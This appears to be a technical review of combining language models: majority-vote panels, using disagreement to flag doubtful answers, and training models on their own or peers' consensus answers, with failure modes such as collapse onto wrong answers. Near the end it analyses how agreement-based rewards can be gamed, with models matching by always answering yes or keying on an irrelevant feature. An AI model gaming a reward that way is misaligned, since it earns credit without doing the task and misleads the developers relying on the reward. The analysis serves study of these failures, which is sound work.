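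Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. In the four-model panel on AIME 2024, removing the Claude or the Kimi model lowered accuracy from 70 to 50 percent, while removing the Qwen or the DeepSeek model raised it to 77 percent. Liu defends the panel on the grounds that users seldom know in advance which model is best. That is a good reason to vote on an unfamiliar subject, but a modest set of labelled questions will often identify a clearly stronger model.

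### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Liu's main result compares the panel with repeated samples from Qwen3-235B, which was apparently one of the weaker members on AIME 2024. In Ma and Zhang's experiments, DeepSeek-R1-8B gained nearly as much from a stronger helper, but the combination did no better than the helper alone. The two sets of results are compatible, because combining models can correct many of one model's errors without outperforming the best model in the group.

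The answer format also affects how well voting works. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, on which any two wrong votes match. AIME answers can be any of a thousand numbers, so wrong answers often differ, and a correct answer can win with only two votes out of four. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found a difference even when the same GPQA-Diamond questions were asked in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In multiple-choice form, at least one model answered almost every question correctly, which leaves room for a better way of choosing between models. In open-ended form, there were some questions that no model answered correctly, and voting cannot recover those.

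The prompts also differed. Liu asked for numbered steps before the answer, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for only "YES" or "NO". Models that work through a problem can make mistakes at different steps and reach different answers. When they answer immediately, a shared initial bias can influence the result more.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues chose questions that several of their models could hardly answer, and gave Gemma-3-4B as many votes as Qwen3-235B, a model nearly sixty times its size. Their results are good evidence against treating agreement as proof, but they provide little evidence about how a panel of similar, capable models would do on problems that each can usually solve.

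### Using disagreement

A panel that is no more accurate than its best member can still show which answers need checking. The table gives the results when Liu's four models answered directly. The last column, calculated from Liu's totals, covers questions on which exactly three models agreed.

| Test | Vote on every question (%) | Share with all four agreeing (%) | Accuracy when all four agree (%) | Accuracy when exactly three agree (%) |
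|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 87 |
| MATH-500 | 95.6 | 85.0 | 99.5 | 89 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 53.4 | 92.5 | 78 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.9 | 13.1 | 76.9 | 64 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8 | 48.0 | 70.2 | 33 |

On MATH-500, a user who accepted only unanimous answers would get answers to 85 percent of the questions, with one error in 200. On MMLU-Pro, the same rule would let through three errors in ten, though marking problems may have inflated that figure. The perfect scores on AIME are weak evidence of reliability because all four models agreed on only 16 questions across the 2024 and 2025 tests, and 16 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 17 percent.

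The last column matters when choosing a threshold. On OlympiadBench, loosening the rule to accept three matching answers lowers the accuracy of all accepted answers only from 92.5 to 88.8 percent, but the added answers are right only 78 percent of the time. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent, so the user should withhold the added answers.

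When models disagree, a program can call more models instead of withholding an answer. Liu first asked two models and called the other two only if the first two disagreed. This matched the four-model vote's accuracy on all five tests where Liu tried it. It used an average of 2.2 model calls per question on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024, where the first two models disagreed on 60 percent of the questions. The match is unsurprising, because once two of four models agree, the other two can at most produce a tie.

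Disagreement can also flag faulty code. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks, Liu ran each model's program on about 25 inputs and counted two programs as agreeing if all their outputs matched. The chosen program passed the final tests 95.2 percent of the time when all the programs agreed and 52.9 percent of the time when they didn't. Overall, the vote scored 90.9 percent, below the best single model's 93.3 percent.

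Some shared errors can be detected even when the models agree. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater, and asked about each claim separately. If two models accept both claims, we can tell without an answer key that they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check then reveals 6 of the 10 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the check can't distinguish those errors from correct answers.

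## Training separate models to agree on an answer

A panel compares models whose training is already finished. Developers can also use agreement earlier, by rewarding a model during training for matching the answer another model favours. This method doesn't require known answers, so in principle it could work on problems nobody has solved. The risk is greater than with a panel, because a wrong reward changes the model's weights and can affect many later answers, while a wrong vote affects only one.

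### Co-training

The idea is older than language models. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied how to classify web pages when only a few have labels. They split the description of each page into two "views": the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. They assumed that either view would be enough to learn from, given enough labels. A separate program learns from each view, and each program's predictions on unlabelled pages become training examples for the other.

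Their analysis also requires the two views to be independent given the correct label. Suppose the program that reads pages labels 100 of them as course pages, but 20 are really staff pages. If the views are independent, the links to those 20 look like the links to any other staff page. Most pages with such links are labeled correctly, so the program that reads links can treat the 20 errors as noise. If pages with misleading text also tend to have misleading links, the errors follow a pattern that the second program learns.

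Two language models that answer the same question read the same words, so they don't have separate views of it. Error correlations in panels of models show that their errors also tend to fall on the same questions. They therefore don't meet Blum and Mitchell's condition, and only experiments can show whether their errors differ enough for each model to improve by training on the other's answers.

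### Rewarding a model for its own majority answer

The simplest way to train on agreement uses only one model and rewards it for matching its own majority answer. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each question and took the majority answer as the target. They then trained the model on 32 of those responses, with a reward of 1 for matching the target and 0 otherwise. Each time a question came up again, they drew new samples and took a new majority answer, so the target could change during training.

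Each model was trained separately on each test's questions, without the answers, and went through the 30 questions of AIME 2024 about 80 times. The accuracy of a single sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, but fell slightly on GPQA-Diamond, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, from 4.6 to 10.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500.

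The trained models did better than a vote among the original model's samples. After training, single samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points higher on AMC than the original model's vote over 16 samples. This is possible because what a model learns from one question can correct its answer to another, and later votes then come from the improved model. Training on one test also raised scores on the others, so the models were not just memorising answers.

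Some of the gain probably came from the model finishing more of its responses rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems, hardly more than its 22.3 percent on the hardest. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2 percent were correct. Many of the original responses probably rambled or reached the limit before giving an answer, and rewarding a model for matching the vote trains it to state one.

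The method worked on AIME 2024 even though the majority answer was right on only 37 percent of the questions at first. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". When the majority answer is wrong, a sample with a different wrong answer still gets a reward of zero, which is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of samples, and 92 percent of the rewards matched those the correct answer would have given.

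That 92 percent overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose that two of eight samples answer the bicycle question with 40, one gives the correct 25, and the other five give five different wrong answers. Five of the eight rewards are correct, but only the two responses that answer 40 earn anything, so the update makes 40 more likely. The 2026 paper *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows that a popular wrong answer can earn rewards and take a growing share of the votes.

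### Taking the target from another model

In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained two models side by side with a peer-majority reward, which scores each model's responses against the other's majority answer. The models share no weights, and the program collects all the samples and finds both majority answers before it updates either model. With three models, each one learns from the next in a ring.

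Both TTRL and Co-RL turn rewards into updates by comparing each response with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose models A and B each answer the bicycle question eight times. A answers 25 three times and 40 five times, while B answers 25 six times and 40 twice. A's majority answer is 40, and B's is 25, which is correct.

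| Responses | Own-majority reward | Advantage | Peer-majority reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three that answer 25 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |
| A: five that answer 40 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| B: six that answer 25 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B: two that answer 40 | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |

Rewarding each model for matching its own majority answer makes A more likely to answer 40 and B more likely to answer 25, which is correct. Rewarding each model for matching the other's majority answer reverses both changes, so A improves and B gets worse. The later outcome depends on which model's majority answer changes first.

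If the shares in the example are the models' real probabilities, B's vote over eight samples is right about 93 percent of the time, and A's is wrong about 76 percent of the time. Training therefore pushes A towards 25 more consistently than it pushes B towards 40. A's majority answer should change to 25 before B's changes to 40, and from then on both models receive the correct target.

### When two models correct each other

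Yang and colleagues worked out where many such steps lead. They treat a question as having only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and let p_A and p_B be the two models' chances of giving the right one. For very small updates and equal learning rates, these chances change at the rates

dp_A/dt = q(p_A) × (2V(p_B) − 1)

dp_B/dt = q(p_B) × (2V(p_A) − 1)

V(p) is the chance that a vote is right if each sample is right with probability p. The term in brackets sets the direction, and is positive if the other model's vote is usually right and negative if it is usually wrong. The factor q(p) is always positive, so it affects only the speed, and q(p) = q(1 − p).

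A model trained on its own majority answer moves towards the answer it already favours. Its probability p of answering correctly rises to 1 if it starts above one half and falls to 0 if it starts below. When two models, A and B, are each rewarded for matching the other's majority answer, both end up right if p_A + p_B starts above 1 and wrong if it starts below 1.

The sum of the two models' starting accuracies matters when one starts above one half and the other below. The weaker model receives mostly correct targets, so its accuracy rises, while the stronger receives mostly wrong ones, so its accuracy falls. If they start equally far from one half, they move at the same speed and meet there. If the stronger model starts further from one half, the weaker one rises above one half before the stronger one falls below it. Each model then gives the other mostly correct targets, and both improve.

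| Starting chance of being right (A, B) | Each trained on its own majority | Trained on each other's majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Both right | Both right |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

In the first row, B reaches the right answer because A is confident in it. In the second, A reaches a wrong answer because of B, although it would have reached the right one by itself.

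Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a test on which p_A and p_B are 0.9 and 0.2 for half of the questions and 0.2 and 0.9 for the other half. Each model ends up right on half of the test with own-majority training and on all of it with peer-majority training. But if the chances are 0.6 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, own-majority training still gives 50 percent accuracy, while peer-majority training gives zero. If every combination of p_A and p_B were equally common, the two methods would do equally well on average.

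The theorem shows that when models learn from each other, more starting points lead to both being right, but more also lead to both being wrong. It therefore doesn't show that learning from another model is better in general. Peer-majority training does better if, on questions where the models' majority answers differ, the samples of the model that is right tend to agree more than those of the model that is wrong. This is plausible because a model's samples usually agree somewhat more when its majority answer is correct, but the relationship is often weak.

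### What the two-answer analysis leaves out

Treating all wrong answers as one makes no difference on yes-or-no questions, and little when nearly all errors are the same. When errors are scattered, it can lead to the wrong prediction. For example, if A is right 60 percent of the time and B is right 30 percent of the time, their chances of being right add up to 0.9, which is less than 1, so the analysis predicts that both models end up wrong. But if B's errors are spread over seven answers at 10 percent each, its most common answer is the correct one. With enough samples, B then gives A the correct target, and both should end up right.

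The simplified analysis also counts two models with different wrong majority answers as agreeing, as if each model's training rewarded the other's mistake. In practice, if B's majority answer is 45 and none of A's sampled answers is 45, all of A's responses get a reward of zero and the update changes nothing. Rewarding A for matching its own majority answer would have strengthened its mistake. Peer-majority training should therefore do less damage on questions with many possible answers than on multiple-choice ones.

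Real training also covers thousands of questions at once. A better method learned on one problem can raise p on another, even if both models start with p below one half there. The equations treat each question separately, so they can explain why two models might correct each other but can't predict a test score.

### What the Co-RL experiments found

Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models on the harder problems in MATH, with 12 samples per question, and tested them on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, GPQA-Diamond and three sets of programming tasks. The full method, Co-RL+, also gives one model in each pair a reworded version of every question. They compared it with four methods that take the reward from the model itself, including TTRL, and with rewards based on the true answers.

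| Average over seven tests | Before training (%) | TTRL (%) | Best method using the model's own signals (%) | Co-RL+ (%) | True answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models also came from TTRL, which uses no second model. Co-RL+ added another 0.8 to 3.4 points.

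It also scored higher than training on the true answers for all four models. This calls for some caution, as another model's majority answer can't be more accurate than the true answer. The majority answer may still have made training easier, since on a hard problem the true answer may match none of a model's samples and so provide no update. But differences of a point or two may also be chance, because Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They averaged the AMC scores over three rounds of testing, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

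The method also beat TTRL in six of eight comparisons using models that read images. The largest difference was 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where TTRL had lowered the score below that of the untrained model.

A weaker partner can help a stronger model. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B together with Qwen2.5-3B, the larger model averaged 57.4 percent, compared with 54.9 percent under TTRL. It reached 55.8 percent when the smaller model supplied the targets but was not trained, so the partner's votes are apparently more useful if the partner improves too. The larger model's gains from a weaker partner also make it less likely that peer-majority rewards work only by passing on a better model's answers.

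The averages may understate the difference in reliability. Late in training, TTRL's accuracy collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B, and both ended about 22 points below Co-RL on MATH-500. The table shows a much smaller gap, so its TTRL scores apparently come from before the decline. A developer without known answers might not know when to stop training. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other recent work has documented such collapses.

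### The same budget for both methods

Co-RL trains two models, so it uses twice the computation of one TTRL run. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained both models in each pair with TTRL. At test time, they took a vote over eight samples per question, either all from one model or four from each model in a pair. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC.

| Who votes | TTRL (%) | Co-RL (%) |
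|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| Both | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Both | 69.7 | 72.3 |

Co-RL scored higher in every row, so neither the extra compute for a second model nor a vote at test time fully explains its advantage. The size of that advantage is less clear. Llama-3.2-3B's ten-point gain comes mostly from GSM8K, where the TTRL version scored 65.7 percent with a vote over eight samples. In the main comparison, it scored 77.9 percent after TTRL training and 73.6 percent before any training. The voting comparison may have used a later, degraded version of the model, or the parser may have missed some answers. Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.3 points, and its scores on GSM8K and AMC were slightly lower with Co-RL.

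Pooling samples from both models did not always help, either. Qwen2.5-7B benefited from the weaker Llama model during Co-RL training, but afterward a vote over Qwen's samples alone was more accurate than a vote over samples from both models.

### Two copies of the same model

Models from different families differ in their pretraining data, design and abilities, so the gains from pairing them don't isolate the effect of separate training runs. In the closest test of that effect, two copies start from the same weights and train on the same problems, so only random sampling makes them differ.

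Yang and colleagues trained all four language models in this way too, and on average the copies beat TTRL. The paper shows this gain in a chart but gives no number for it. Accuracy rose from TTRL to two copies, then to different families, then to reworded questions. TTRL averaged 47.9 percent over the four models and Co-RL+ averaged 49.8, so the copies must have gained less than 1.9 points. Each setting had only one training run.

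The two-answer analysis doesn't explain even this small gain. Two copies start with the same chance of being right, so their chances add up to more than 1 only if each is above one half. In that case, own-majority training would have succeeded too. The copies may have become different enough during training to correct each other.

A simpler explanation is that a response no longer helps choose the target it is scored against. When a model learns from its own vote, an unlucky set of samples produces a wrong target, and the wrong answers in that set are then rewarded for matching it. In the equations, removing this link changes the speed of training but not its direction. With three samples per question and a 70 percent chance that each is right, two copies trained on each other's votes would improve about 40 percent faster than one model trained on its own vote.

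A single model might get the same benefit without a copy. A developer could test this by drawing two groups of samples from the model and scoring each group against the other's majority answer. If that worked as well as using two copies, separate weights would not be the cause of the gain. Yang and colleagues do not report such a test.

At the end of training, the majority answers of the two copies matched on 79.8 percent of problems on average. Part of the disagreement on the remaining 20 percent is sampling noise rather than an effect of separate training. On a close question, two votes over 12 samples can differ even if both come from the same weights. Yang and colleagues set TTRL's agreement at 100 percent by definition, because it involves only one vote, so that figure can't serve as a baseline for the noise.

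### More varied pairs

Pairs of models from different families agreed less at the end of training, on 68.4 percent of problems. Before training, they had more to learn from each other, because exactly one model was right on 29 to 31 percent of problems. For two samples from the same model, exactly one was right on 19 to 25 percent.

Training one model on the original questions and the other on reworded versions lowered final agreement further, to 60.4 percent. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each training problem without changing the answer. Most of the new versions placed the problem in a concrete scene and were about twice as long. For example, one problem asks how many vertical asymptotes the graph of 2/(x² + x − 6) has, and the rewritten version presents the formula as the temperature of a chemical reaction over time. Using two wordings brings the method closer to the two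 views in co-training, though the mathematics behind both versions is the same.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.9 percent with TTRL, 58.2 percent with Llama-3.1-8B as its partner, and 58.3 percent with both that partner and reworded questions. Most of the gain over TTRL therefore came from the partner.

Across the four models and three kinds of pair, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over TTRL (0.88). This supports the idea that the models benefit from their differences, but there are only twelve results, and some come from models that trained together, so they aren't fully independent. A partner from another family also has different knowledge, which could both raise accuracy and lower agreement. Agreement can't be the only thing that matters, since a partner that answered at random would disagree nearly all the time without helping the other model learn.

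### Learning from peers that don't change

Liu, whose *LLMs as a Jury* compared panels with repeated sampling, also tested agreement as a training signal. The model being trained produced eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems. For each problem, a program kept up to two solutions whose answers matched a target, and Liu fine-tuned the model on those. The target was the model's own majority answer, the true answer, or the consensus of three other models that were not trained (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B).

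| Change in accuracy (points) | Own majority | Peers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH-500 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GPQA | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +3.7 | +5.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | +3.3 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

Training the smaller model on its peers' consensus produced most of the gain on MATH-500 that training on the true answers did, and three times the gain from training on its own majority answers. For the larger model, training on its own majority answers worked about as well as training on the peers' consensus. Liu writes that peer consensus matched or beat own-majority training on every test, but own-majority training scored slightly higher on MATH-500 and GPQA. Those differences are too small to mean much, because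 Liu ran each version only once and treats differences of less than a point as noise.

Liu attributes the narrower gap to the 7B model's more reliable samples, which leave fewer systematic errors for the peers to correct. The strength of the peers may matter just as much. Two of them are 7B models specialised in mathematics, so they were probably better judges of the answer than the 1.5B model, whether or not their errors were independent. They had less of an advantage over the 7B learner. The two learners also differed in training, since only the smaller one had already been instruction-tuned.

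Training also helps only if the learner has room to improve. None of the three targets changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already solved 76 percent of the MATH problems.

### Learning from answers given in turn

In the methods above, each model answers without being given the other models' responses. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have the models answer in turn and give each one all the earlier responses. The last response serves as the group's answer. The order of the models changes with each pass through the questions, and each model trains on its own response.

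How strongly a model trains on its response depends on how well that response predicts the group's answer. For response y_i and final response y_N to question x, the score is

r_i = log p(y_N | x, y_i) − log p(y_N | x)

Both probabilities come from the model that wrote y_i. The score is positive if reading its own response makes the final one seem more likely to that model. The weight on the training example is then

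α_i = 1 / (1 + exp(r_i / 3))

A model's response has a weight of about 0.27 if it makes the final response 20 times as likely, and about 0.73 if it makes the final response one-twentieth as likely. The last model trains on its own response at full weight.

Feng and colleagues describe the larger weights as stronger corrections for responses that don't fit the group's answer. But the training step, as their formula defines it, makes a model's own response more likely, so the larger weights reinforce the poorly fitting responses most. The method may still work because a model that has read other solutions often writes a better one than it would have alone, and training on that response could pass on some of the improvement.

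The method was tested on Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were trained on the test questions without their answers. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points on a set of problems with simultaneous equations, 2.2 on MATH-500 problems with whole-number answers, and 4.3 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Fine-tuning on responses that matched a majority vote raised the same averages by only 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2 points. The new method did better in all nine combinations of model and test.

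The new method also beat ordinary self-training, in which each model learns from its own answers, in all nine combinations. Some differences were small compared with the variation across random seeds. On MATH-500, for example, LLaMA-3.2-1B averaged 26.7 percent with the new method (standard deviation 2.0 points) and 24.7 percent with self-training (1.4 points). The difference was much clearer for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MultiArith, which scored 90.2 percent with the new method and 83.2 percent with self-training.

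These results show that small models can improve by reading each other's solutions. They provide little evidence about the value of independent agreement, because later answers may copy earlier ones. The groups also always combined different models rather than copies of the same model, so the results can't show how much of the gain required separate training.

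## How rewarding agreement goes wrong

A model trained on its own majority answer can lose a correct answer that it used to give. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the bicycle question, 25, in 40 percent of samples and the wrong answer, 40, in the rest. A vote over nine samples picks 25 about 27 percent of the time, and training then makes 25 more likely; otherwise, training makes 40 more likely. If the share of 25 falls to 30 percent, it wins only 10 percent of votes, and at 20 percent it wins 2 percent.

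Eventually, all nine sampled answers are 40. Every response then gets the same reward, so none scores above the group's average and the question produces no update. Only training on other questions could then make the model answer 25 again.

### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows this happening to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on AIME 2025. The share of samples that gave the majority answer rose towards 100 percent, while accuracy fell from 0.8 percent to zero. The drop was much larger on the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, where TTRL took the same model from 39.5 to 10.9 percent. Those questions have up to ten options each, so giving the same letter every time would score about as well.

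| MMLU-Pro mathematics | Before training (%) | TTRL (%) | Cautious updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5 | Collapsed | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4 | 76.1 | 77.2 |

Models that were more accurate at the start generally did better under TTRL, but of two models that started within two points of each other, one improved and the other got worse. The last column shows results for the study's own method, which makes smaller updates on questions where the samples agree less. It also stores a question's responses once they all agree, and trains on the stored responses if a later vote picks a different answer. The method uses a different training algorithm from TTRL, which may account for part of the improvement.

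Cautious updates did not prevent a collapse on AIME 2025 for the first two models in the table. Low agreement can show that the majority answer might change if the model were sampled again. But when the model clearly prefers a wrong answer, agreement can't distinguish it from a right one, and taking more samples only makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

### Correct answers that disappear

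Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through TTRL training. On the MATH-500 questions where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up less accurate or was always wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58 percent of the time early in training, but almost never by the final third. Questions that had lost accuracy rarely recovered.

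This damage did not show in the average score. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, although the model got worse on 53.8 percent of the questions. The stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse on 13.8 percent and Qwen3-4B on only 0.8 percent.

Across the three models and two tests, Lin and colleagues counted 21.6 percent of questions as degraded and 0.7 percent as learned, a ratio of 31 to 1. That ratio makes the training look worse than it was, because they describe a learned question as one that went from unsolved to solved. A question that rose from 30 to 90 percent accuracy would not count.

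Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes:

- It reduces the reward while a question's majority answer keeps changing.
- It gives a small reward to any other answer that has at least a quarter of the samples.
- It often skips questions on which several answers used to compete and one now dominates.

Average accuracy over four tests rose from 24.1 percent under TTRL to 29.2 for Llama, from 42.3 to 45.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6 to 59.7 for Qwen3-4B. These changes in method give a correct minority answer more time to become the majority, but they provide no way to check whether the majority answer is right.

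### A useful vote can be a bad training target

The same loop can appear without reinforcement learning. For *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) wrote a program that draws the same data as a chart in eight styles, so the correct answer to a question about the data stays the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, answered 64.4 percent of questions correctly from one chart and 70.1 percent when they combined its answers from all eight.

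Combining the model's answers had helped at test time, but fine-tuning it on 250 chart questions, with its own combined answers as the labels, made it less accurate. In all five runs, the model agreed with itself more on two types of chart left out of training, but the accuracy of its combined answers on them fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. Accuracy also fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the types it had trained on.

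An earlier study by Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos reported gains on nine tests from a similar method. The new result does not refute that study, because the earlier work used ordinary images, other models and a different way of combining answers. Khanbayov and Kurban tested the training on only one model and one fine-tuning set-up.

Agreement can guarantee a correct answer when a model's wrong samples are spread across different answers. Suppose no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/L of the wrong samples. Then no wrong answer can have more than 1/L of all samples, so any answer with a larger share must be correct. If L is 2, an answer with more than half of the samples is always correct.

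L can be measured on questions with known answers. When the model's most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50 across models, corresponding to thresholds of 67 to 75 percent. Because these are medians, about half of the wrong majorities were more concentrated, so a safe threshold would have to be higher. Training on agreement also tends to concentrate wrong answers, so a threshold measured before training may not be safe afterwards.

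### Checking answers by running code

A developer can break the loop with evidence that doesn't come from the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model called the verifier turns each response's calculation into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the response counts as five votes instead of one. Suppose six samples answer 40 and two answer 25. If only the two that answer 25 pass, 25 wins by ten votes to six.

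With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8 percent under TTRL to 20.8. The gain on MATH-500 was smaller, from 73.0 to 74.6, but the method beat TTRL with all five models on all three tests. It also worked on logic puzzles, with a logic solver in place of Python. TTRL lowered accuracy on these from 52.1 to 48.6 percent, while the checked version raised it to 78.5.

The method needs a task that a program can check and a verifier that can write the program. Because the program follows the response's own reasoning, it should catch arithmetic slips better than misread questions. For example, a program that subtracts 20 from 60 would confirm the wrong answer to the bicycle question. The verifier also judged only about 73 percent of responses correctly, so the method gives extra votes to responses that pass instead of discarding those that fail. With a very weak verifier,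 the targets were less stable than under plain voting.

A separately trained verifier was not always necessary. It added only 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained more, scoring 16.7 percent on AIME 2024 when it checked its own responses and 20.8 percent when a separate coding model checked them.

### Training a verifier at the same time

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that under TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to 80 percent as Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained. Their method uses one model both to answer questions and to check the answers. The model reads up to eight responses that gave the majority answer and judges whether each is correct. CoVerRL drops the question unless the model judges most of these responses correct.

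The model learns to judge answers by training on equal numbers of responses with the majority answer and the least common answer. Its reward counts the majority answer as correct. When the model rejects a response, it also practises writing a better one.

Across four tests, CoVerRL's final answers were on average 4.7 to 5.9 points more accurate than TTRL's, depending on the model. This includes the benefit of checking and revising each answer at test time, and the gain on first attempts was 2.7 to 3.8 points. When Lin and colleagues ran CoVerRL on their own models and tests, it beat TTRL by 3.5 points for the weakest model but by only 1.0 and 0.4 points for the other two.

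CoVerRL needs a verifier that reasons in writing. Without written reasoning, the verifier's responses shrank from more than 500 tokens to a bare verdict within 100 training steps, and its judgements became less accurate. CoVerRL also needs a balance of right and wrong examples. In a similar method without that balance, the verifier learned to reject everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45 percent to nearly zero.

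After training, the Qwen3-1.7B verifier caught only about half of the wrong responses, up from 22 percent at the start. Its training labels come from the vote, so when the majority is wrong, the verifier can learn to accept a wrong answer.

### Agreement that carries no information

Peer-majority rewards use another model's majority answer as the target, but if both models favour the same wrong answer, training still makes that answer more likely. Models can also earn these rewards without answering the question.

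Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They match when both are right (81 percent of the time) or both are wrong (1 percent), for a total of 82 percent. Two models that always answer yes match 100 percent of the time, so they get a higher reward for matching.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, describe the same problem with customer reviews. In their example, customers rate a plumber and earn money only if their rating matches another customer's. A matching good rating pays $1.54 and a matching bad one $2.62. If the other customers are honest, a customer earns the most by being honest too, about $1.40 per rating on average. But if all customers always report bad work, each earns $2.62 per rating.

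One remedy compares each rating with at least four others and pays more when all but one match, because even a good plumber sometimes does bad work, so honest ratings can differ. To set those payments, a developer must know how often honest ratings differ, which is seldom known for new questions.

A simpler correction is to subtract how often the models' answers match when each model is answering a different question. Two models that always say yes match as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score zero.

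| What both models do | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to answer, each right 90% of the time | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Say yes if the question has an irrelevant feature | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The correction does not prevent the case in the last row, where both models base their answers on a feature of the question instead of trying to answer it. The feature could be anything both models can easily detect, such as whether the question contains a number, as long as half of the questions have it and it is unrelated to the correct answer. The models' answers then vary between questions but always match, so they score higher than models that try to answer, even though they are right only half the time.

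### What peer prediction proves

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that compare people's reports with each other and aim to make honesty pay best. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied one such rule to language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. For each pair of judges, it uses the determinant

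D = P(yes, yes) × P(no, no) − P(yes, no) × P(no, yes)

where P(yes, no), for example, is how often the first judge says yes and the other says no. The program splits the questions into two groups, calculates a version of D for each from the counts, and multiplies the two results. In the three cases in the table, D is 0.41² − 0.09² = 0.16 for models that try to answer, 0 for models that always say yes, and 0.5² = 0.25 for models that report the irrelevant feature. The same gap therefore remains.

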